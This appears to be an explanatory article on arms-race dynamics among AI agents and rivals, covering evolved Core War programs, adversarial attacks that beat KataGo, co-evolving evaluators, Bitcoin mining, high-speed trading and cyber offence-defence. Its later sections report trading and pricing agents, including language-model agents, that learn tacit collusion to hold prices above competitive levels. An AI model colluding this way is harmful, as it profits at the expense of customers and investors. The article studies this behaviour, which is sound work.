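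Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without any search, warriors written by the language model beat only 1.7 per cent of them on average. After 1,000 steps of search per opponent, the evolved warriors together beat or tied with 283 of the 294, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only about 28 per cent. Most had specialised in exploiting one opponent's weaknesses.

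They then ran the full algorithm from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written programs. Champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these programs than earlier champions did, and one evolved warrior beat 80 per cent of them. The human programs stayed the same, so the improvement was in absolute capability. It came from the compute used to design the warriors, since each warrior executes one instruction per turn and so had no compute advantage during a battle.

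Champions from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, meaning they did well and badly against the same human programs, but their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend is weak, however, and appears only when they combine many runs.

The warriors settle down within each run partly because of how the experiment is set up. The newest champion makes up half of the opposition in round 2 but only a tenth in round 10, so each new opponent changes the task less than the one before. This would slow the warriors' evolution even if better designs were still available, but it doesn't explain why separate runs arrive at similar behaviour.

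The opponents in Digital Red Queen do not respond, which is an important difference from a race between AI agents. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a shorter account of the same work, says that a more realistic version would let many agents evolve at once. A later project, *DEI* (2026), partly does this. Several language models run their own searches and exchange champions, so each search also faces opponents designed by other models.

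### Cycles, forgetting and stalemate

Two populations can keep adapting to each other without improving. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, each player with its own probabilities of choosing the three moves. When one population played too much paper, the other evolved towards scissors, which led the first to evolve towards rock, and so on. The populations returned to their starting point about every 40 generations, so later players were no better than their ancestors.

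Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each agent v has a rating f(v), and its margin of victory over an agent w is

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Self-play works well when an agent that beats the latest version of itself also beats every earlier version. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's wins and losses against all possible opponents cancel out, so no agent is better than any other overall.

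Their disc game is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in a disc, and v's margin over w is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

where the subscripts mark the two coordinates of each point. An agent on the edge of the disc does best against an opponent a quarter turn anticlockwise from it. The best reply to any opponent is therefore the point on the edge a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. Suppose self-play starts on the edge and finds the best reply every time. After four replies it is back at the first agent. Every agent on the way beat its predecessor by the widest possible margin, yet the fourth agent loses to the first by that same margin.

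Forgetting makes cycles more likely. An agent that trains only against recent opponents can lose a skill that none of them requires, and an old opponent can then beat it. Digital Red Queen offers some evidence of this. When each new warrior faced only the latest champion, many trios of champions formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Using up to ten past champions as opponents reduced the number of these cycles by 77 per cent.

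A race can also stall because one side gets too far ahead, which Shi, Xie and Li (2025) call detachment in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*. If every member of the weaker population loses every contest, selection cannot favor the better ones, and the population drifts at random. The stronger side also learns little, because, as Balduzzi and colleagues note, an agent that already wins nearly every game against a much weaker opponent gets almost no training signal. Rapid improvement may therefore require evenly matched rivals as well as produce them, and a large lead in compute could slow both sides down.

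Evenly matched rivals can still get stuck at a low level. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described such "mediocre stable states" in 1998. Leike and colleagues' two matching-pennies players never try anything new and are in a similar position. A CIAO plot would show no progress, although the players' results against each other would look like those of two experts.

### Where cycles lie in real games

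Most games that people play are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the balance depends on skill. If height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles, a game has the shape of a spinning top. There are few ways to play very well or to lose every time, but many ways to play moderately well.

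"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" first proves that enormous cycles of strategies exist. In many games, players can use their opening moves as a code to announce which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed table, which can contain any pattern of wins and losses. In Go, each player can transmit about 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1,000 strategies in which each one beats the next. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so these strategies belong in the wide middle of the spinning top.

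Czarnecki and colleagues tested whether real games have the predicted shape by assembling about 1,000 players for each of several games, including Connect Four and noughts and crosses. Most were programs that searched to varying depths, and some tried to lose. They sorted the players into layers. The top layer contained the players in the equilibrium mixture, the next contained those in the equilibrium mixture of the remaining players, and so on. The layers were largest at middling skill and smaller at both ends. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in online chess games between people. Cycles were most common among players rated between 1300 and 1700.

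Training against a varied set of opponents can prevent cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated a simple form of learning in which a new player replaces the oldest member of a population if it beats the population on average. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, nearly all populations reached the best strategies. In the disc game, no population was large enough to do so.

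DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used this principle on a large scale by training in a league that included "exploiters", agents that look for weaknesses in the others. Balduzzi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents in two games that involve dividing limited resources. Training each agent against the opponents it already beat or tied with made the population more varied and gave the best results, while ordinary self-play, judged by its final agent, did worst.

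It can also help to score each agent partly against a stable opponent. Shi and colleagues use a "marker" opponent that changes only when the population has clearly changed. In rock-paper-scissors without a marker, their evolutionary algorithm ended slightly further from the ideal random strategy than it started. With a marker, it came very close to that strategy. In a version of the game with 1,000 moves, however, the marker helped only slightly.

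If real games are shaped like spinning tops, strong agents have mostly left behind the cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so getting better against each other should make them better against opponents in general. Go programs are a hard test of this idea.

### Weak programs that beat superhuman Go players

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by self-play and far surpasses the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversary programs solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's neural network while choosing moves to predict its replies.

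The first adversary used 0.13 per cent as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this mistake and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. With less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, the new adversary won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo used 10 million search steps per move and the adversary only 600, the adversary still won 72 per cent.

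Both adversaries lose to amateur Go players, yet they beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The ratio premise predicts very different results. With the exponent of 0.62 from the history of Go programs, a player with 14 per cent of its opponent's compute should win about 23 per cent of games, and one with 0.13 per cent should win fewer than 2 per cent. If unlimited compute would let KataGo win every game, its relative bound against the second adversary is about 97 points, while the adversary's is at most 3. Under the ratio premise, KataGo should have the smaller bound because it has seven times the compute.

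This comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, which could not respond while the adversary trained. KataGo also had to prepare for any opponent, while the adversary used all its compute to learn to beat KataGo. The ratio premise may still describe players that train in the same way, such as the Hex models. But real rivals can choose how to use their compute, and a small amount used to study one opponent can outweigh a large amount used to build general skill.

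The results also conflict with the simplest picture of the spinning top, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Czarnecki and colleagues allow for exceptions. They guarantee only that a higher layer does at least as well as a lower one when the best mixture of strategies from each is compared, and they warn that learning algorithms may find weak strategies that exploit a particular opponent. Their sample of search programs probably would not have included one like the adversary.

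### Attempts to repair the Go programs

The ring trick is easy to explain to a beginner, so a superhuman Go program should be able to learn a defence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three approaches to defending against it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

To defend against the attack, KataGo's developer began in December 2022 to start a small fraction of the program's self-play games from positions typical of it. After this training, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, its win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence had. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of the new attacks to the training games. Another adversary still won 56 per cent of games against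 the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched heavily.

The next defence was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat each adversary within its round and kept beating the earlier ones. The adversaries also did well against older versions of KataGo. A CIAO plot of this contest would have shown steady progress on both sides.

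Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It was trained with less than 5 per cent as much compute as the final KataGo and won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate level of search. It again won by capturing a ring, but one with a different shape. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat the adversaries it had met but still could not reliably defend against ring captures in general.

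More search during play did make KataGo harder to beat. When KataGo quadrupled its search, the new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much training compute to learn to beat it, roughly the increase expected under the ratio premise. But this is only one comparison, and most of the increase arose because practice games against a slower opponent use more compute.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to the same kind of attack. They suspect that self-play is responsible. An agent whose only opponent reasons as it does may never be punished for its mistakes.

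### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Programs can also co-evolve with the standards used to evaluate them. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical versions try out changes and keep the ones that raise their score on a fixed test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator improve as well.

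The system divides the search into epochs. During each epoch, a single fixed AI evaluator grades every agent, so the grades are comparable. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples that people have already graded or that have an objective answer. At the end of the epoch, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it scores higher on these examples. The system then discards all of the old evaluator's grades. When a stricter evaluator takes over, the same agents get lower scores, which rise again as the agents improve.

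On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 68.8 per cent of the tasks at its low-effort setting. A search with a fixed standard found an agent that used the same model at the same setting and solved 75.0 per cent. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's agent solved 82.1 per cent. The two searches were about level at equal compute, but the fixed-standard search then stopped finding better agents.

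Results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of papers from the Red Queen Gödel Machine's writer, compared with 21.8 per cent from a writer developed under a fixed reviewer with equal resources for search. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, but the other three also accepted more of its papers. In mathematical proofs, its best agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the agent scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

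Judges can also develop biases. A reviewer from the fixed-standard search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still agreed with the known verdicts 80 per cent of the time.

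Apart from this step, the agents and their judges cooperate more than they compete. In the coding experiments, over 80 per cent of the successful changes improved code that both used. The system therefore supports the idea that a changing standard can keep capability growing, but it isn't a test of rivalry. It also relies on fixed, human-graded examples, much as other experiments rely on outside opponents.

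### Language models as rivals

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), two groups of language-model agents follow written rules, called constitutions, that co-evolve. In a public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, which grows before everyone shares it. One group's rules favour cooperation, while the other tries to benefit without contributing. Over 30 generations, the cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782, so the two ended almost level.

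The rising scores in both groups look like Red Queen dynamics with growing capability, but the scores alone can't confirm it. A public goods game is not zero-sum, so both scores can rise because the players create more wealth together. Only matches against fixed or past opponents would show whether either group had become a stronger competitor.

Other experiments in the same study show how much the result depends on the conditions. When the game scored each group separately, no contest developed until the search rewarded a group for its lead over the other. In a different game on a grid, the two sides again finished close together, but the attackers dominated when the sides had unequal information. Requiring the attackers to coordinate put them far behind, although the cooperators' rules stayed the same. When the search tried each set of attackers' rules only twice, luck distorted the scores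 and the attackers got worse over time, but with five trials each, they stayed strong for all 30 generations.

In robotics, one side can stay ahead even though both keep adapting. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) pits programs that attack a simulated humanoid robot against programs that defend it. The defenders first checked message order and whether the robot's reported position was plausible. Attackers could get round these checks by making old data look new or by shifting the reported position gradually, so the defenders added limits on both. In the third generation, the robot still never reached its goal when an attack and a defence ran together.

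In total, 30 of 40 attacks stopped an undefended robot. When the robot faced these 30 attacks with a defence, it reached its goal in only 11 of 90 trials. In another 30 trials, the defended robot faced attacks that had failed against the undefended one, and it failed in 16. Some defences may therefore have done more harm than good under attack, although none caused a failure when there was no attack.

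## Trading and Bitcoin mining as races for relative position

Bitcoin miners and high-speed traders have spent years buying faster technology, and their rivals have bought it too. Bitcoin's rules make the ratio premise true, because they tie a miner's income to its share of all the computing power in use. Trading fits the premise less exactly, because its race for speed depends on how exchanges process orders, and because some trading and pricing programs learn in simulations to hold back instead of competing.

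### How Bitcoin cancels out faster computers

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. A network of computers records its transactions in blocks, and miners compete to add the next one. A miner's machines combine the block with a number, put the combination through a fixed calculation, and repeat this with different numbers until a result falls below a target. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner who makes twice as many guesses per second finds twice as many blocks on average. Whoever finds a block receives a subsidy of new bitcoin, currently 3.125, plus small transaction fees.

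Mining difficulty measures how hard it is to find a hash below the target. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) explains that the network resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that a block arrives every 10 minutes on average, or 144 times a day. In a message collected in Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *인용하기 좋은 사토시의 글*, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, wrote that the difficulty rises in proportion as computers get faster "to keep the total new production constant".

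A miner that makes h guesses per second, out of H for the whole network, therefore earns an average subsidy of

144 × 3.125 × h/H = 450 × h/H bitcoin a day

This is the ratio form of the contest success function with an exponent of 1. A miner with 1 per cent of the total computing power earns 4.5 bitcoin a day. If every miner's computing power grows tenfold, blocks at first arrive every minute and the miner earns 45 bitcoin a day. Each reset can raise the difficulty at most fourfold, so after two resets, about a week later, blocks take 10 minutes again and the miner is back to 4.5 bitcoin a day. With unlimited computing power, the miner would find every block and earn 450 bitcoin a day, so its relative bound is 445.5 bitcoin a day both before and after the change.

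Unlike Hex players, miners never reach a performance ceiling, because the difficulty rises whenever they improve.

On 27 November 2026, Bitcoin's mining difficulty rose 7.61 per cent because the previous 2,016 blocks had taken 13 days instead of the intended 14. According to BTC Mining Markets, the network's computing power is 1,038.6 exahashes per second, where an exahash is a billion billion guesses. A miner with 1 per cent of that power could expect 4.5 bitcoin a day. But a miner that had 1 per cent of the power implied by the old difficulty and bought no new machines now had 0.93 per cent and could expect about 4.2 bitcoin a day.

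Bitcoin's rules don't enforce the premise that every miner gains equally, since no miner has to keep buying machines. Mining difficulty reached a record of about 156 trillion in October 2025 and fell by about 20 per cent by the following June, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). It has only partly recovered. In late November 2026 the network had about 8 per cent less computing power than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics firm Glassnode cited in 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026). This was the first annual fall since China banned mining in 2021. A miner that started the year with 1 per cent of the network's computing power and kept all its machines running would have ended it with almost 1.1 per cent, without buying anything.

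Glassnode attributes the fall to a lower bitcoin price, which led miners to switch off some less efficient machines. This fits contest theory, which predicts that rivals spend in proportion to the prize. The 450 bitcoin issued each day were worth about $37 million at the end of October and about $27 million four weeks later.

### Faster traders and a constant prize

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied how these traders compete over two securities that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and the other is a fund traded in New York. When the price of one jumps, the other takes a few milliseconds to follow. Until it does, a trader can buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one at a nearly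 certain profit. These opportunities appeared about a thousand times a day and were worth about $75 million a year.

The median trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, because firms had invested heavily in speed. A program that took 50 milliseconds to react would have been fast enough for more than half of the opportunities in 2005, but fewer than half in 2011. Yet the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded throughout. The number of opportunities varied from year to year, almost entirely because price volatility did.

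Budish and colleagues argue that competition can't eliminate such profits, because each security trades separately and the two prices never move at exactly the same instant. Over a whole day in 2011, the prices were almost perfectly correlated, but over one-millisecond intervals they were almost uncorrelated. Faster traders shortened the opportunity without removing it, so the race only raised the speed a firm needed to win.

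In 2010, Spread Networks finished a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut it to 8.5, so firms that had paid to use the cable for an advantage now needed microwaves to keep up.

These results show that a race can continue near a performance ceiling, although they concern the prize and not whether particular firms kept their places. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so no round trip can take much less than 8. But exchanges process orders one at a time, and the first to arrive takes the whole opportunity, however small its lead. Firms therefore went on to compete over microseconds (millionths of a second), for example by renting space for their computers next to the exchange's.

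### Winners and losers in London

Ordinary market data don't record failed attempts to trade or cancel, so Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about 350 large British stocks over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These included orders that arrived too late to trade, and requests to cancel an outdated price that came after someone had accepted it. A cluster of orders and cancellation requests, some successful and some not, indicates a race.

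Each of the 100 largest stocks had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these stocks, or 44 per cent if messages up to 3 milliseconds apart are counted in the same race. The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, a long extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange.

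Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of wins and 87 per cent of losses. They evidently had similar speeds, since a firm clearly faster than the rest would seldom lose. A Red Queen race should look like this at any one time, but nine weeks of data can't show whether the six stayed evenly matched for years. Most other traders hardly took part in the race, so the equal-gain premise could at most describe a small group of leaders.

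The microsecond margins also suggest that the absolute gap between two firms' reaction times matters, as well as the ratio. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the first loser's, and won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Suppose that one firm reacts in 10 milliseconds and another in 20. Random delays of a few microseconds never change the winner. If both firms become 10,000 times as fast, they react in 1 and 2 microseconds. The ratio is still two to one, but the gap is only one microsecond, so random delays decide many of the races. Unless the exchange's delays shrink too, faster technology for both firms reduces the leader's advantage.

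### A theory of racing for compute

The opportunities in these studies are easy to see, and the fastest trader gets them. Traders also look for patterns that others haven't noticed, which can take a lot of computation. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) treats a market's structure as whatever a trader can learn about it with a given compute budget. Epiplexity measures this structure in bits. It depends on how many bits a model saves in describing market data compared with a simple benchmark, after subtracting the bits needed to describe the model itself. Prices that look like noise to a trader with little compute may therefore contain a pattern that a trader with more compute can use.

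A pattern in market data is profitable only while few traders can find it. As other traders' compute grows, they find it too, and their trades move prices until the profit is gone. A trader that adds compute to get ahead therefore also helps reduce the profit from patterns that it and others already trade on.

In the paper's Red Queen proposition, identical traders in this situation all expand their compute at the same positive rate if getting ahead is rewarding enough. None gains on the others, and all earn less than if they had agreed to hold back.

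To derive the condition for this equilibrium, let each of N traders choose the rate γᵢ at which its compute grows, and let γ̄ be the average of these rates. Trader i's payoff is

Uᵢ = R(γᵢ − γ̄) − c(γᵢ) − δ(γ̄)S

R is the benefit of growing faster than average, which rises by less and less as the lead increases. The cost of growth is c. S is the trader's stock of private patterns. These patterns lose a fraction δ of their value, and δ rises with average growth. If two traders' compute grows at different rates, the ratio of their compute changes, so the model resembles the ratio premise.

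Suppose that one trader raises its growth rate slightly. The average rises by 1/N as much, so the trader's lead over the average rises by only 1 − 1/N as much. The trader should keep raising its rate until the extra benefit, minus the extra damage to its own patterns, equals the extra cost:

R′(γᵢ − γ̄)(1 − 1/N) − δ′(γ̄)S/N = c′(γᵢ)

Here a prime marks the rate at which a function rises. Identical traders all choose the same rate, γ*, so nobody is ahead of the average and the condition becomes

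R′(0)(1 − 1/N) − δ′(γ*)S/N = c′(γ*)

Suppose there are two firms, with payoffs in millions of dollars a year relative to what they would earn if neither expanded. Let R(x) = 10x − x², c(γ) = γ² and S = 2, and suppose each unit of average growth destroys $1 million per unit of S. The left side of the condition is then 10/2 − 2/2 = 4 and the right side is 2γ*, so γ* = 2. The table shows what happens if each firm either expands at this rate or not at all.

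| Choice | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither expands | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first expands | +3 | −13 |
| Both expand | −8 | −8 |

When both expand, neither has a lead. Each spends $4 million on growth and loses another $4 million as rivals discover its patterns. Both would be better off if neither expanded, but either could then gain $3 million by expanding alone. A firm that stopped while its rival continued would lose $13 million instead of $8 million. Budish and colleagues describe the race for speed as the same kind of prisoner's dilemma.

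Cheaper compute hurts both firms in this example. If the cost of growth halves, to γ²/2, both firms expand at a rate of 4 and each loses $16 million. In the contests described earlier, equal rivals spent the same amount at any price of compute, and their profits didn't change. Here they spend twice as much and also lose their existing patterns faster.

The number of firms also affects the growth rate. With ten firms at the original cost, the rate rises from 2 to 4.4 because each firm bears only a tenth of the damage it does to everyone's patterns. But two firms with five times as many private patterns to protect wouldn't race at all, because the damage to their own patterns would cancel the benefit of getting ahead.

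This theoretical model doesn't establish that real traders stay level. Positions don't change in the model because it assumes that all traders are identical. The more useful result is that no trader wants to be the first to stop. Noguer i Alonso suggests that machine learning has raised spending on compute and data without raising the total excess returns of informed traders, but doesn't test this claim.

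The theory also applies to AI trading agents. A trader who alone knows something useful can trade on it slowly, so the price moves little before the trader finishes. If several traders know the same thing, each hurries to trade before the others, and the profit soon disappears. Agents built on the same widely available AI models would tend to find the same patterns, so Noguer i Alonso expects them to use up the profits almost immediately. An agent with unusual data or methods could keep its profits for longer, which would give firms a reason to make their agents different.

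### Auctions that remove the reward for speed

Budish and colleagues propose to end the race for speed with frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as one second, and then executes them together at a single price. If one firm reacts a millisecond faster than another, its lead matters only when news breaks so late in the interval that the faster firm can still send an order and the slower one can't. That window lasts about one millisecond of each one-second interval, so the lead is worth only a thousandth as much as in continuous trading. If news breaks earlier, both firms can respond, and the one that offers the better price gets the trade.

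Batch auctions would end the race to be first but probably not the race for compute. A program with up to a second to prepare its order can do much more calculation than one with a few milliseconds, and a better forecast would still be profitable. Batch auctions might therefore make compute more valuable in some markets and make cables and microwave links less valuable.

Exchanges have had mixed results with batch auctions. After Taiwan's stock exchange replaced them with continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, although faster traders took more of the gains (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Batching delays the effect of news on prices, because news that arrives just after one auction can't affect them until the next. Longer intervals between auctions make prices more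 outdated, while shorter ones bring back part of the reward for speed.

Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. The European Union's market regulator found in 2019 that 99.9 per cent of the orders in these auctions were tied to prices from elsewhere. Such auctions can't replace the continuous markets they take their prices from, where the race for speed continues. The American exchange IEX instead delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

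### Programs that learn to hold back

Rivals can also end a race themselves through tacit collusion, in which competitors keep profits above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. The premise that the agents are rivals then fails, at least in part, because they no longer compete as hard as they could. They profit mainly at the expense of their customers or other investors, whose compute may not have grown at all.

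In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few trading programs are given an asset's true value. Large orders push the price towards this value and leave less profit for everyone, so the programs earn more together if they all trade cautiously. Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. The programs couldn't communicate, but they learned to make higher profits than they would have made by competing.

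They did so in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored new information, the programs learned to punish each other. If the price moved far enough to suggest that one of them had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, which lowered everyone's profits. Under other conditions, they became cautious through a flaw in their learning. A program that places a large order and has bad luck underrates such orders and stops placing them, so it never corrects its estimate. If it has good luck, it keeps placing them until the results correct the estimate. Large orders depend more on luck, so the programs tend to give them up.

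In a further experiment, the programs could also choose how advanced their own learning algorithm would be. They sometimes settled on less advanced algorithms, even though either could have gained by upgrading alone. The opposite happens in Noguer i Alonso's model, where nobody can hold back without losing ground. But the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, and the rules of the market stayed the same throughout, whereas real markets keep changing.

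Brown objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that programs can't collude without agreement or intent. The rivalry premise doesn't depend on whether their behavior is called collusion, but it matters whether the programs hold back because they would otherwise be punished or because they have learned badly.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether rivals punish an agent for competing harder. They copied a running simulation, forced one agent in the copy to compete harder for a single round, and compared its rival's behaviour with the original. Q-learning traders had moved 86 per cent of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, in which all the traders together earn as much as a monopolist would. Yet when one traded more aggressively, its rival didn't respond, and the aggressive trader made more money. With less random trading,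 rivals responded weakly, but the aggressive trader still made more money. In a different simulation, where Q-learning programs set prices for competing products, rivals responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money.

Collusion that arises because agents learn badly should be fragile, since an agent that tried aggressive trading often enough would discover that it is profitable. Cheaper compute lets agents try more actions more often, so it could restore competition in such cases. But where rivals punish aggressive trading, a better learner would find that holding back really is more profitable.

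### Pricing agents based on language models

Language models can set high prices without anyone telling them to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which small changes to the instructions strongly affected prices. Prices also rose when the researchers inserted concerns about price wars into the agents' written reasoning.

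*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such results depend on the agents being alike. Its agents ran on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and repeatedly set prices for competing products. Patient agents were told to maximize long-term profit, while short-sighted ones considered only the near future.

| Agents in the market | Price above competitive level |
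|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion settled on almost the same high prices as two equal models did, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. A more capable agent therefore won't necessarily use its advantage against its rival. With five agents, however, prices came close to the competitive level.

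High prices alone don't prove that agents are restraining each other. When Tran and Yu forced price cuts on language models that had instructions but no special training, only one of nine kinds of agent punished the cuts. Tran and Yu attribute most of the other high prices to crude habits, such as choosing prices in a familiar range whatever the currency. In their trading simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

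Training can produce agents that punish price cuts or agents that don't. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep prices high but never to punish a cut. When they trained the model against a rival that kept undercutting it, in four of nine runs it learned to match price cuts closely enough to make large ones unprofitable. Both kinds of agent earned the same high profits when paired with copies of themselves, but only the second kind could defend those profits against a rival that cut its prices sharply.

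Other learning methods lead to competition. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) identifies algorithms that reach competitive prices in the same kind of market where Q-learning programs and language models collude. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), Wang, Ventre and Polukarov simulate programs that offer to buy and sell shares, and find that a self-interested program can win most of the market by competing.

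These are all simulations, but there is some evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used it. If a firm's rivals still set prices in another way, none of them would join it in avoiding price cuts.

The collusion experiments and Noguer i Alonso's theory point in opposite directions on agents built on the same models. In the theory, similar agents find the same patterns and race each other until the profit is gone. In the experiments, similarity helps agents keep profits high, and mixing algorithms makes them compete. The number of agents may explain part of the difference. Two or three agents can learn to hold back because each has a large effect on the others, but in a market with many agents, one that holds back mostly leaves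 more profit for the rest. AI agents may therefore compete most reliably in crowded markets and least reliably where a few similar agents meet repeatedly.

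## Races between attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders of computer systems do different kinds of work, unlike Hex players or high-frequency traders, who do the same work as their rivals. If compute helps one kind of work more than the other, doubling it for both sides changes the balance between them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, an attacker needs only one success and chooses whom to strike and when, while a defender designs the network and can watch what happens on it. Lohn finds no single answer to whether AI will help attack or defence.

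### Growth that helps attackers first and defenders later

Military analysts often describe the balance between offence and defence as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition assumes only the ratio matters, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They ask what happens to an attacker's success when both sides invest more and the ratio stays the same.

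One of their models concerns software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two search independently, the defender has missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's finds, so the average number that only the attacker knows is

S = A × (N − D)/N

The table applies this to a system with ten flaws and two sides that search equally hard.

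| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Attacker's relative bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column also shows the defender's relative bound, since a defender with unlimited compute would find every flaw. The defender's bound rises and then falls, while the attacker's shrinks throughout.

When both sides search little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker flaws that the defender has missed. As both search more, the defender finds most of the flaws. Once the defender has found all ten, even an attacker who searches twice as hard has none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for an army defending a border, where a small force leaves gaps and a large enough one covers every point.

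The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover everything, which is doubtful in missile defence because interceptors would get in each other's way. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is 25 in an attack of 100 missiles and 250 in an attack of 1,000. The defender's success rate is the same in both attacks, as the ratio premise predicts, but ten times as many missiles get through in the larger one.

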